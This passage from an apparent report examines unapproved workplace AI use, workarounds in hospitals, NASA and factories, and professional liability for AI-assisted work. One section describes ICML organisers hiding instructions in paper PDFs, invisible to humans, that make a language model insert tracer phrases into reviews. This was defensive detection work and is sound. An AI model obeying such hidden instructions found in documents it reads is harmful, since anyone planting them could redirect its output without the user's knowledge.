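Usage records do not depend on employees reporting their AI use honestly. Akamai, an internet security company, recently bought LayerX, whose software monitors how a company's staff use AI. In Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), 47 per cent of workplace AI conversations ran through personal accounts. Others ran through free or personal subscriptions under a company email address, bringing the share outside any company licence to more than half.

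Verizon found a higher figure, with 67 per cent of AI users on company devices using a non-corporate account, according to National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). Unlike Verizon, Akamai counted conversations rather than people, so a few heavy users with company accounts could lower its figure. Akamai's average user had 36 conversations, and the busiest 5 per cent had at least 144 each.

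Both companies recorded which account people used but not whether they had permission. An engineer who uses a personal account with a manager's permission therefore appears in these data as a risk, while one who pastes a secret into the approved tool does not.

Records also miss a lot, so they are best read as a minimum. Canale and Soulis explain that a company's network shows an encrypted connection to an AI service but not which program opened it. It doesn't show laptops used outside the office network, or models that run entirely on the laptop. They built a program to look for unapproved AI agents on Windows computers and tested it on 12 artificial agents. It detected every agent in most runs, but it found an agent that ran only occasionally in about a third of scans.

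For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 senior people at 27 Australian companies that run communications, energy and water services. Only one organisation had seen no unapproved AI use, which it attributed to early and comprehensive blocking. At another, a manager guessed that "close to 80 or 90%" of people used unapproved AI.

That is only a guess, and the organisation with the block cannot see its employees' phones. Still, it blocked the tools before staff had come to depend on them. An early block is probably easier to keep in place than a late one like Monument Health's, though one organisation is very little evidence.

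### A promise that organisers could check

Peer review is a rare case where someone tested whether experts had followed a rule on AI. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in AI research, relies on researchers to review one another's papers. It had two policies for 2026: Policy A banned reviewers from using language models, and Policy B let them use one to understand a paper and polish the wording of a review. According to ICML's *LLM Policy*, one aim was to respect authors who did not want their papers fed to a model.

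*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' own account, reports that they assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either policy would do. Everyone under the ban had therefore agreed to it, whereas the English consultant described the infection programme as "dumped on top of us".

The organisers then hid an instruction in the PDF of every paper, invisible to human readers but not to a language model, to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so any given pair had a chance of less than one in ten billion of being picked. If a reviewer uploaded the paper and pasted the model's answer into the form, the phrases would usually appear. Every flagged review was checked by hand, and the organisers put the probability of even one false accusation at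 0.0001.

The organisers caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1 per cent of all reviews, which is far below the rates in the surveys. The share among people who had promised not to use AI was higher, because the total includes reviews written under Policy B. In the organisers' tests, the trick worked more than 80 per cent of the time on most models. But it caught only careless reviewers, because it was public knowledge for nearly the whole review period and a reviewer could defeat it by rewriting the text.

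ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers. Some of those papers presumably had co-authors who had broken no rule. The organisers did not judge whether the AI-written reviews were any worse, so the case is evidence of a broken promise and extra work for the people who had to find new reviewers, but not of bad reviews.

Employers cannot rely on agreement alone, because some experts will break a rule they chose, even in a field where they understand the technology better than almost anyone. The organisers could act only because they had a test that almost never flags people who followed the rule. Most employers have no such test, and this one will catch fewer people now that reviewers know to look for it.

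### Doctors and lawyers

General surveys provide little information about the professions, and surveys of doctors and lawyers often measure AI use without recording whether it was approved. One exception is a late-2025 survey of about 500 American health workers and administrators by Wolters Kluwer, which sells reference software to hospitals. Nearly one in five had used an unapproved AI tool, about 40 per cent had come across one at work, and about one in ten had used one directly in caring for patients. The most common reason for using one was speed, followed by the lack of an approved tool or the better features of the unapproved one.

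Those figures are well below the general ones. Health workers may be more careful, since patient privacy is part of their training, or more reluctant to admit to unapproved use. Many also have jobs where a chatbot is little help. The sample included administrators, so the figure for doctors alone could be quite different.

The best evidence about lawyers is a week of web traffic recorded at Hill Dickinson, much of which broke the firm's AI policy. The total probably includes traffic from support staff and trainees as well as lawyers.

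### Why people do it, and why they hide it

People most readily cite time as their reason for using unapproved tools. Sixty per cent of BlackFog's respondents agreed that these tools were worth the security risk if they helped them work faster or meet a deadline. This fits what the New Zealand health union said about workload. KPMG found a modest link between strain at work and careless use of AI (a correlation of 0.31), which would account for about a tenth of the variation in careless use between people.

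The next reason for unapproved use is poor official tools. In the TrustedTech survey, employees said the approved alternatives did not meet their needs or did not exist. Among Lenovo's respondents, 22 per cent said their employer provided no AI tools, and 44 per cent of PagerDuty's had used AI to get round limits in approved software. Employers can address this directly by buying better tools.

Many people also don't know the rules. In the KPMG study, 56 per cent of AI users had used tools without knowing whether they were allowed to, and almost one in five employees did not know whether their organisation had a policy. It seems wrong to call it defiance when, for example, a doctor uses an unapproved AI scribe without having seen the list of approved ones.

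Fear of being judged explains why people hide their AI use better than it explains why they use AI. About 30 per cent of PagerDuty's respondents said they kept quiet because of restrictive policies or worry about how colleagues would react, and 29 per cent because they were unsure of the rules. In the Microsoft and LinkedIn study, 52 per cent of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Experts have more to lose by admitting that they relied on AI for their thinking, because their reputation rests on what they know.

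Employers therefore need different remedies for unapproved use and for concealment. A better approved tool may move people off their private accounts, but a lawyer who is ashamed of needing help will hide their use of that too. Some employers now require staff to use AI. Nearly half of employees told KPMG that they worried about being left behind if they did not use it, and a requirement can only add to that worry. The same person may feel pressure to use AI and embarrassment about having used it.

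### The people who write the rules

Senior staff seem to use unapproved AI more than junior staff do. In the TrustedTech survey, 65 per cent of decision-makers used it, against 31 per cent of the staff below them. BlackFog found a similar divide in attitudes, with 69 per cent of the most senior executives thinking that speed mattered more than privacy or security, compared with 37 per cent of administrative staff.

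Senior people may use unapproved AI more because they use AI more in general. In the TrustedTech survey, 78 per cent of decision-makers felt confident with AI tools, against 43 per cent of other staff. The published figures do not allow a fair comparison, which would include only people who use AI equally often. Help Net Security also notes that decision-makers were more likely to think their employer monitored AI use, and that some may avoid approved platforms for that reason.

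Even if senior people are no worse than other heavy users, their actions have larger effects because they handle the most sensitive documents. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues also heard of system administrators, who have unusually wide access, using AI informally. Junior staff notice what senior people do, and 81 per cent of respondents to the PagerDuty survey believed that their leaders operated under different standards. The law firms Smigel studied had few written rules because juniors copied partners, and juniors can pick up bad habits in the same way.

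In early 2026 Politico reported that the acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect US government networks, had uploaded sensitive but unclassified internal documents to the public version of ChatGPT. He had obtained special permission to use the tool while it was blocked for most of his department's staff. Akamai cites the episode as proof that experts can leak data too. It also shows the risk of granting exceptions, because the block would have prevented the upload if it had applied to him.

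### What harm has it done?

There is far more evidence of unapproved AI use than of harm from it. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found unapproved use at 26 of 27 infrastructure operators, but no major incident at any of them. They still consider it a growing danger, because nobody can reconstruct what an unlogged tool contributed to a decision. KPMG found that 56 per cent of employees who use AI had made mistakes in their work because of it, but this figure includes approved tools and trivial errors.

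#### IBM's breach costs

The most quoted figures on harm come from IBM's yearly study of data breaches, carried out by the Ponemon Institute. In the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), 20 per cent of 600 organisations reported a security incident involving unapproved AI. Breaches at organisations with a lot of unapproved AI cost an average of $4.74 million, which is $670,000 more than at those with little or none. People often confuse this figure with the average cost of breaches that involved unapproved AI, which was $4.63 million, about $200,000 above the average for all breaches.

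The 2026 figures are higher. The share of incidents involving unapproved AI rose to 43 per cent, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) gives their average cost as $5.39 million. The average for all breaches was $4.99 million.

Every organisation in these studies had already suffered a breach, so the figures cannot show how likely unapproved AI is to cause one. In 2025 the researchers asked whether organisations had experienced an incident "involving" unapproved AI, which need not have caused the breach. Organisations where staff use whatever tools they like may also be larger or less well run in other ways, and those differences could explain the extra cost. The sample also changes each year, and some of the rise from 20 to 43 per cent may come from companies learning to look for the problem.

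IBM acknowledges most of this, warning in its report that the sample was not scientific, that no margin of error applies, and that the costs are partly extrapolated. IBM also sells security products. The figures are nearly useless for doctors, because only 2 per cent of the organisations in the 2025 sample, about a dozen, were in health care.

Averages cannot show whether a ban or an approved list would have prevented these breaches. IBM (2026) reported that more than a fifth of organisations had a breach aimed at their AI models or applications. The usual causes were compromised connected software and badly configured cloud systems. An approved tool can have both problems, so approval does not guarantee security.

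#### Samsung's source code

Samsung is a poor example of unapproved AI use, though it is the standard one, because the employees involved had reportedly been allowed to use ChatGPT. In the usual account, summarised by Canale and Soulis, the company banned generative AI in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. But according to Korean press reports at the time, the chip division had only just allowed its staff to use ChatGPT, with a warning to be careful about company information. Within weeks, engineers had pasted in program code to get help with it, and another employee had pasted in a meeting transcript to get minutes.

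Samsung had allowed staff to use ChatGPT but not to enter this data. A list of approved tools would not have prevented the leaks, because ChatGPT was in effect on it. A duty to verify the output would have been irrelevant, since nobody complained that the answers were wrong. A ban on ChatGPT would probably have prevented most of the leaks, at least on company computers, and they came soon after Samsung lifted its earlier restriction. Software that blocked source code from leaving the network would probably have prevented most of them too, while leaving staff free to use ChatGPT for everything else.

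Samsung first limited the length of prompts. In May 2023 it banned generative AI on company devices and networks, calling the ban temporary while it prepared a secure alternative. By November it had announced its own model, Gauss, which employees were already using. No public report shows that a competitor obtained the code, so the known harm is Samsung's loss of control over it.

#### False citations in court

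Language models sometimes invent court cases that sound real, and lawyers have filed documents that rely on them. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of decisions about such filings, which had reached several hundred by the end of 2025. Many of the filings came from people without a lawyer. These errors are unusually visible because the other side has a strong reason to check the cases, and judges publish their decisions. No opposing side checks a patient's notes for false sentences, so the number of court cases is weak evidence of which profession makes more mistakes.

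In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a prisoner sued Alabama prison officials. Lawyers from Butler Snow, the firm defending the officials, filed two motions with false citations. One lawyer had used ChatGPT to find support for statements in a colleague's draft and had added the results without checking them. The firm had warned its lawyers about this and restricted the use of such tools for legal research, and the lawyer admitted that he knew better. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not punish the firm, which she thought had acted reasonably.

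Neither the firm's restriction nor his duty as a lawyer to check what he files stopped him. Blocking ChatGPT on the firm's computers might have, though he could still have used his phone. Better approved research tools might also have helped, but he could presumably already search for cases in the ordinary way and took the quicker route. The colleague who signed the motions had not checked the added citations either, so the second signature did not work as a safeguard. What the supervising lawyers owed the court is a separate legal question.

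In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California insurance dispute, the lawyers' AI tools included some that a careful firm would approve. A lawyer at one firm prepared an outline for a brief with Google's Gemini and two specialist legal products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. He sent it to lawyers at a second firm, K&L Gates, without telling them that AI had helped to write it. They used it in the brief, and nobody checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. When the retired judge handling the issue questioned two of the citations, the lawyers sent a corrected version that still contained invented material. The judge ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 and threw out the brief.

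A ban on general chatbots would have ruled out Gemini but not the other two tools. Nobody established publicly which program produced which error, so we can't know whether a ban would have prevented the errors. An approved list might have made things worse if the lawyers had taken it to mean that output from specialist tools needs less checking.

The lawyers in both cases already had a duty to verify. In *Lacey* it failed because two firms shared the work and each could assume that the other had checked it. The second firm also did not know that the draft contained AI research, an example of the concealment that recurs in the surveys. A rule that staff must disclose AI research in a draft would have helped more than any rule about which tool to use, and so would making one person responsible for opening every cited case before a brief goes out.

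A firm can partly automate that check with a program that looks up each citation and blocks the document's release if it cannot find a case. There is almost never a legitimate reason to make an exception, and the program would have caught the invented cases in both lawsuits whether or not anyone admitted to using AI. A lawyer would still have to read the cases, because the program would not catch a brief that misstates what a real case says.

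## Do workarounds protect people or hide danger?

Surveys can measure how many people bypass their employer's rules on AI, but not whether they were right to do so. Researchers have studied that question for longer among nurses, space engineers, trainee surgeons and factory workers. In some studies, staff defeated a safety check, while in others they did better work once their managers could not watch them.

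### Nurses and barcodes

Many hospitals require a nurse to scan two barcodes before giving a drug, one on the patient's wristband and one on the packet. A computer compares them with the prescription and sounds an alarm if the patient, drug, dose or time is wrong. Hardly anyone else can catch a mistake at that stage.

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) lists 15 kinds of workaround, based on research at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. The researchers shadowed nurses, sat in on staff meetings and read a month of computer logs. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes, clipboards and the scanner itself, or wore several on one sleeve. They scanned one packet repeatedly instead of scanning each one, and muted alarms that might disturb patients. When a nurse scans a copy on a doorframe, the computer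 confirms the patient's identity and leaves the same record as a proper check, although nobody has checked who is in the bed.

Koppel and colleagues found 31 probable causes of the workarounds, and most had little to do with carelessness. On some packets, a label reminding nurses to scan the barcode covered it. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries died, and some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms.

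In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses gave 10.3 per cent of drugs without a scan that confirmed the drug. They had to enter a reason each time, but for 24,620 of the 31,772 drugs the entry meant only that the barcode would not scan. The hospitals therefore knew how often nurses skipped the check, but usually not whether the label, the scanner or the nurse was the cause.

The researchers listed the errors that each workaround could cause, such as giving a drug to the wrong patient, but did not measure how many happened. Their figures allow a rough estimate. Over a year, the alarms apparently led nurses to change what they were doing 23,828 times, or nearly four times in every 1,000 scans. If mismatches were as common among the drugs that nurses gave without a scan, about 125 a month would have triggered no alarm. Nurses who read the label would have caught some of those.

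Later evidence also links workarounds to errors. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* draws on disguised observation at four Dutch hospitals from 2014 to 2016. Nurses used workarounds in 66 per cent of medication administrations, and errors were more common when they did. Difficult conditions, such as a rushed shift, may explain part of that link by causing both workarounds and mistakes.

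### Engineers who followed the rules

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas escaping through a joint in a booster rocket. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the disaster for nine years and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. In *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996), she says she took up the subject because she believed that managers had broken safety rules. Well into her first full year of research, she realised that the actions she had taken for violations were consistent with NASA's own rules.

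The joint's design allowed for no damage to the seals. When seals first came back eroded, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and let the shuttle fly again. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compares the Challenger and Columbia accidents, that first decision was the turning point. Afterwards engineers treated erosion as expected, and when worse damage appeared, they widened the range they considered normal to include it.

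Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the warnings did not alarm shuttle engineers. A flight with damage was often followed by flights with little or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Some incidents seemed too unusual to happen again. In January 1985, after a shuttle had spent three exceptionally cold nights on the launch pad, gas got past the first seal and reached the second. Engineers saw that they needed cold-weather data, but collecting it had a low priority because they thought such cold was unlikely to return. Meanwhile, seal erosion became so frequent that it looked routine.

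The forecast for Challenger's launch was colder still. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay. NASA normally expected engineers to prove that a flight was safe, but on a conference call that night managers expected them to prove that it was unsafe. The engineers had no figures for such temperatures, and Roger Boisjoly could only say that the cold was "away from goodness". Thiokol's managers then voted, without the engineers, to accept the risk, and nobody spoke when a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add.

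Vaughan called the gradual change in what people accept "normalisation of deviance". The phrase is now a common warning against workarounds, but the engineers did not use one. They recorded the erosion and presented it at the formal review before each flight, and senior managers approved it. Being open about a departure therefore does not guarantee that anyone will see how far it has gone.

Vaughan's explanation is detailed, but it works backwards from a disaster. Many organisations get used to small faults and never have an accident, so one case cannot show how dangerous the habit usually is. The Columbia board's agreement with her is not independent support because, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents.

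That chapter also describes a workaround that might have saved lives. In January 2003 a large piece of foam struck the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers at the Kennedy Space Center bypassed the mission's managers and asked the Department of Defense directly for images of the damage. The managers cancelled the request and apologised to the department because the engineers had not used "proper channels". Columbia broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. Nobody can be sure the images would have led to a rescue, but by insisting on procedure the managers lost the best chance of finding out how bad the damage was.

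### Surgeons who taught themselves

Some workarounds make up for an official system that has stopped working. In open surgery, a senior surgeon needs a trainee's hands, so trainees learn by doing more of each operation as they improve. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon can control all the instruments from a console while the trainee watches. Matt Beane, a UC Santa Barbara researcher who studies how people learn to work with new technology, told the university that these trainees get ten to twenty times less practice.

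For *Shadow Learning* (2019), Beane compared training in open and robotic surgery at five hospitals, then interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more. He spent 478 hours watching 94 operations, according to *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). The approved way of learning worked for open surgery but not for robotic surgery. Only a small minority of trainees became good at robotic surgery, and they did so by departing from the profession's norms. They specialised in it early instead of training more broadly, and they rehearsed with simulators and videos when they should have been learning at the operating table. They also took opportunities to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision.

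Unofficial practice gave future patients some competent robotic surgeons, but it disadvantaged other trainees. Senior surgeons prefer to hand the console to someone who already uses it well, so trainees who had practised privately also got more of the scarce time on it. Most of the others finished their training with little robotic skill. Beane also warned that the profession was producing too few experts to meet demand. Because nobody forbade the unofficial practice and it produced a few good surgeons every year, hospitals had little reason to notice that their official training no longer worked.

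Beane did not compare patient outcomes, so his study cannot show whether operations by poorly supervised trainees went worse. He does show that the workaround solved a problem for only a few trainees.

### Workers behind a curtain

In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), the Harvard management researcher Ethan Bernstein found a clearer benefit at a mobile phone factory in southern China that employed 14,000 people. Managers could see across the factory floor, and hat colours showed people's rank. For the study, three Chinese-born students worked on the assembly lines without telling their colleagues that they were researchers.

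Fellow workers soon taught the students two ways to do each job, one for when a manager was near and a faster one for the rest of the time. The official way to fit a numbered cover to a circuit board was to apply each label separately and then scan it. Workers instead scanned the labels while they were still on the roll, which one student thought was at least four times faster. The workers earned a flat rate, so working faster didn't earn them more. They hid their methods because explaining them to managers took time and risked trouble.

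Bernstein then returned to run an experiment. He had planned to make the work more visible, but a worker remarked that the line would be more productive behind curtains, so he tested her idea instead. He chose two of the 16 lines at random and hung curtains around them for five months. Each line had a day and a night shift, so he compared four groups of workers behind curtains with 28 other groups.

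Average output behind the curtains rose from 216 to 240 faultless devices an hour, while the other lines stayed at about 218. Bernstein estimated that the curtains added about 15 to 25 devices an hour, or 7 to 12 per cent, depending on the analysis. The workers probably did not improve because of the attention of being studied, since the night shift improved too and believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing.

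Workers told the researchers that they could now fix small problems at once, swap tasks when someone fell behind, and try out ideas before having to defend them. For serious faults they still opened the curtain and called an engineer. The curtain hid how people worked, but managers could still follow each line's output on their computers.

The study covered one factory and only two curtained lines. Its result also depends on faults showing up quickly, since Bernstein counted only devices that passed their tests. A doctor who develops a better way of summarising records has no such test, and a summary that leaves out an allergy may look complete.

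The same factory shows how secrecy can do harm. Managers allotted one worker to each station, but the lines could not meet their targets that way, so the lines added extra workers and sent them to a rest area when a visitor was due. One student noticed that the hourly board always showed the line exactly on target. Managers who trusted the board would have concluded that their staffing plan worked, and might well have raised the next target.

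### Problems that nobody hears about

Much of the harm from a workaround comes later, because the problem that caused it remains. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and saw 194 things go wrong. Twenty-eight were errors, and 166 were obstacles such as missing drugs or broken equipment. Nurses dealt with 93 per cent of the obstacles by finding a way to carry on, without telling anyone who could have removed the cause. One nurse who ran out of clean sheets took several sets from another ward, which may then have run short.

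These were mostly hospitals known for excellent nursing, and nothing suggests the nurses were lazy. Most of those observed for a whole shift stayed about 45 minutes late without pay. Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per shift to obstacles that someone could have removed, but reporting them would have taken more time away from patients. Seven in ten of those interviewed believed their manager expected them to cope alone, and many took pride in doing so. Tucker and Edmondson concluded that a hospital learns most from staff whom managers usually find annoying, such as the "noisy complainer".

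An intensive care nurse moved a sleeping child to the cancer ward and left him there in a specialised bed that her unit needed back. Instead of just returning the bed, a nurse on the ward rang the other unit's manager, apologised for raising the matter, and explained what had happened so that it would not happen again. Only 7 per cent of the responses included any attempt, like hers, to draw attention to a problem.

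How an organisation responds to such a call depends partly on what it thinks rules are for. *Working to Rule, or Working Safely?*, a 2013 review by the safety researchers Andrew Hale and David Borys, compared two views. (David Borys is not the Borys who wrote with Adler.) The first is that specialists work out the best method in advance and everyone else carries it out, so managers treat a departure as a violation and respond with training, supervision or punishment. The second is that no rule can foresee every situation, so skill includes knowing how to adapt rules, and the people who use them should keep revising them.

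Hale and Borys thought that the command view suits beginners and simple, predictable work, and that experts in complicated work need more freedom. They recommended a cycle in which the organisation looks for departures from a rule, discusses them with the people involved, and then either changes the rule or explains better why it should stand. This is close to what Adler and Borys meant by enabling rules. Under this approach, a hospital that found barcodes on its doorframes would ask why the wristbands kept failing before it disciplined anyone.

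The cycle cannot start if nobody mentions the departure from the rule. A nurse who privately adapts a rule changes it only for herself, however good her reasons. She may also not know what the rule protects against. The copy on the doorframe usually belongs to the person in the bed, so experience leads her to believe that using it is safe.

### When colleagues notice

Colleagues often notice a departure from the rules long before a manager does. Tarrant, Leslie and colleagues (2017), who observed English intensive care units during the Matching Michigan programme, found in *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns* that staff corrected one another constantly and usually gently. When a doctor was about to inject a drug into a patient's line without cleaning the connection, a nurse immediately said she would fetch a wipe. Others used jokes, a private word or a public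 scolding. When one doctor kept ignoring requests to wash his hands, a senior nurse told the medical director, and the next day the doctor scrubbed thoroughly.

The doctors Freidson studied had mostly kept quiet about one another's mistakes. In these units, doctors and nurses worked at the same bedside, so departures from the rules were easier to see, but only some staff had the rank to do anything about them. At one unit a nurse offered a consultant a sterile gown, and when he refused it she could only leave it on the trolley. An infection control nurse noticed doctors wearing watches against the rules and let it pass, because she needed their cooperation later.

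Staff stopped objecting once everyone had the same habit. In one unit, people who had to put on an apron before approaching a bed stood behind a red line on the floor and shouted to the patients instead. Elsewhere, two consultants mocked a junior doctor for asking for a surgical cap, which good practice required.

Colleagues are most likely to catch a departure from proper practice when they can see it, know what should have been done, and can object without repercussions. Even then, they usually correct it on the spot without reporting it. If twenty doctors forget the same wipe and twenty nurses remind them, the patients are safe, but the hospital does not learn that the wipes are in the wrong place.

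### Reporting without punishment

Aviation has the best-known way of sharing such information more widely. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly hit the same high ground after a similar misunderstanding. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

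The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the scheme in 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong, including their own errors. NASA staff contact the sender if they need more detail, then remove the names and return the identifying part of the form as a receipt. They warn the FAA and others about hazards and put the anonymous accounts in a public database.

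The FAA does not use these reports to punish people. If it learns of a breach in another way, it can still record a violation, but it normally waives the fine or suspension if the person reported the event within ten days. The waiver applies only if the breach was unintentional and involved no crime or accident, and the person had no other violation in the previous five years.

The scheme has collected well over a million reports, but they cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose what to send. Staff can also avoid reporting without breaking any rule. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a research review, mentions a study in which nurses got round the duty to report errors by redefining what counted as an error.

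A report also does no good unless someone interprets it correctly and has the power to act. NASA had been running the aviation reporting scheme for almost ten years when Challenger exploded, and its own managers had many reports about O-rings.

### A patient's notes in a public chatbot

Suppose a doctor wants to give a patient a letter that explains a serious diagnosis in plain words. The hospital's approved AI scribe cannot write one, so he pastes the patient's notes into a public chatbot on his phone. The letter is accurate and the patient is grateful.

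If he tells nobody, the hospital will not find out, because its network records do not cover his phone. A colleague would notice a missing gown but has no reason to look at his screen. He will probably do it again, since nothing bad seems to have happened, and may recommend it to others. The habit could become normal faster than accepting seal damage did at NASA, where engineers got the seals back after most flights and could measure the damage. A doctor gets no sign of what happened to the notes. The good letter is evidence of how well the chatbot writes, but not of where the data went. The hospital also does not learn of his useful idea, and patients on the next ward go on getting letters they cannot understand.

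If the hospital finds out and disciplines him, it learns about one case, possibly months late. Other doctors learn that the hospital takes the rule seriously, and some will stop, but those who carry on will take more care not to be caught. Punishment still makes sense for a doctor who continues after a warning, or who looks up records out of curiosity. In the intensive care units, too, staff usually spoke quietly to the person before doing anything harsher.

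If he reports it the same day, the hospital may still get the notes deleted, and it can decide whether it has to tell the patient. It also learns that its approved tool lacks something doctors need. Five similar reports from different wards would be a good argument for buying a tool that can write such letters.

The aviation rules would not protect this doctor, because he pasted the notes in on purpose. Most workarounds are deliberate, so a hospital that copied those rules exactly would miss most of the reports it wanted. It could instead promise not to discipline staff the first time they promptly report a shortcut taken for a patient's sake. If the promise covered later reports too, doctors could treat reporting as permission to continue.

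The hospital cannot promise secrecy. Under European and British data protection law, it generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator of a leak that puts people at risk. American privacy rules require hospitals to apply appropriate sanctions to staff who break them, so a hospital can respond mildly but cannot offer a general amnesty. It is better to explain these limits to doctors before they confess.

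Doctors would also have less to confess if they had somewhere safe to experiment. A hospital could give them an AI program under contract, with invented patients to practise on, and agree not to monitor who tries what. Like Bernstein's curtain, this would give them privacy to experiment, but errors in a letter are harder to spot than faulty phones, so colleagues would need to check a new method's results against cases they already knew well before anyone used it on real patients.

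Above all, staff need to see that reporting leads to something. One nurse told Tucker and Edmondson that her colleagues used to suggest changes, but nobody listened and they gave up. NASA publishes a monthly bulletin, *Callback*, which retells some aviation reports without names, so pilots can see that somebody reads them. A hospital could publish a similar one-page bulletin of its AI reports and add what it bought, changed or refused to change as a result.

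## Who is responsible when a professional follows or refuses an AI tool?

A hospital can promise not to discipline a doctor who admits to a shortcut, but it cannot promise what a court or licensing body will do. When AI-assisted work harms someone, the patient or client may sue, the employer may dismiss the professional, and the regulator may suspend or remove their licence. Employers often pay the damages, because most legal systems hold them liable for their employees' negligence, but they cannot take on the loss of a licence. A professional who relied on a poor tool may therefore lose their career even if the organisation that bought it pays the damages.

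The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human who takes the blame for a system they hardly controlled, much as the front of a car is built to take the force of a crash. How far the law puts professionals in that position varies a good deal by profession.

### Lawyers

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct, and nearly every state has adopted some version of them as binding. Under Rule 5.1, partners and managers must make reasonable efforts to see that the firm has measures to ensure that its lawyers follow the rules. Rule 5.3 extends this duty to help from people and services outside the profession. A supervisor is also personally responsible for a junior's breach if the supervisor ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing.

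Under Rule 5.2, junior lawyers must follow the professional conduct rules even when a supervisor tells them otherwise, unless the supervisor has given a reasonable answer to an arguable question. Suppose a partner has studied a chatbot's confidentiality terms and tells an associate that a client's contract may be entered into it. The associate may rely on the partner if careful lawyers could disagree about those terms. But if the partner says there is no time to check the citations in a brief due tonight, an associate who files it unchecked breaches the rules along with the partner, because the duty to check is not open to argument.

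The ABA applied these rules to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Managers should set clear policies on which uses the firm permits, and supervisors should make sure staff are trained to follow them. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task, but the lawyer stays responsible for the result. Lawyers need a client's informed consent before they put confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter isn't enough. The ABA also thought it conceivable that lawyers would one day have to use such tools to do some tasks competently, in which case the profession itself would be requiring their use. The opinion is advisory, but state regulators often follow the ABA.

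Lawyers must not let an employer direct their professional judgment. A firm can therefore probably require an associate to run a research program, but not to file what the program drafts. An associate who refuses may still lose their job. In *Wieder v. Skala* (1992), New York's highest court let an associate sue the firm that dismissed him after he insisted on reporting a colleague's dishonesty. A year earlier, however, the Illinois Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim by a company's in-house lawyer.

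English judges have recently turned their attention to managers. On 6 June 2025 the Divisional Court, a panel of senior judges in the High Court, decided two cases together in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). In the first, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. According to Burges Salmon's *Professional conduct and AI*, she denied using generative AI, and nobody proved that she had, but the judges found that she had given no coherent explanation. She had filed false citations before, but nobody had told the regulator because she and her head of chambers (the barristers' equivalent of a managing partner) had given assurances. In the second case, a solicitor had relied on legal research done by his client, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

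The judges held that lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research must also check it. Edge (2025) quotes their comparison with a lawyer who uses a trainee's work or something found on the internet. They also said that heads of chambers and managing partners must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that every lawyer understands and meets these duties. Local Government Lawyer's *Senior judges fire warning over misuse of AI before courts* reports their view that guidance alone is insufficient. At future hearings about lawyers' misconduct, courts will ask whether the leaders met this responsibility. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators but decided against contempt proceedings for the barrister, partly because the people who trained her, supervised her and gave her work might also have failed.

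The firm in *Johnson v. Dunn* was not punished, but an English managing partner who could show only a warning would now be in a weaker position. The Divisional Court did not specify which measures would be enough, which leaves firms uncertain but also lets a two-person practice take different measures from a firm of a thousand. The rules may become more definite. Ahmed and Akhter report in *Managing AI at the coalface* that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil court procedure, has set up a working group on AI in court documents that will consider changes to the procedural rules.

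### Doctors and nurses

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents American medical regulators, advised in 2024 that doctors who use AI remain responsible for their decisions and should be able to explain why they followed or departed from the AI's recommendations.

Many states also limit how far an employer may direct a doctor. California generally bars companies without a medical licence from practising medicine, and since 1 January 2026 its law SB 351 has specifically forbidden private equity groups and hedge funds to interfere with the clinical judgment of doctors and dentists. The law leaves clinicians to decide matters such as which diagnostic tests a patient needs. It also leaves them to approve a practice's medical equipment, which arguably includes a diagnostic program but probably not an AI scribe. An order to treat every patient as the program recommends would be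 hard to reconcile with rules like these. But an employer can usually get a similar result without such an order, for example by making the program's suggestion the default and allowing only ten minutes per patient.

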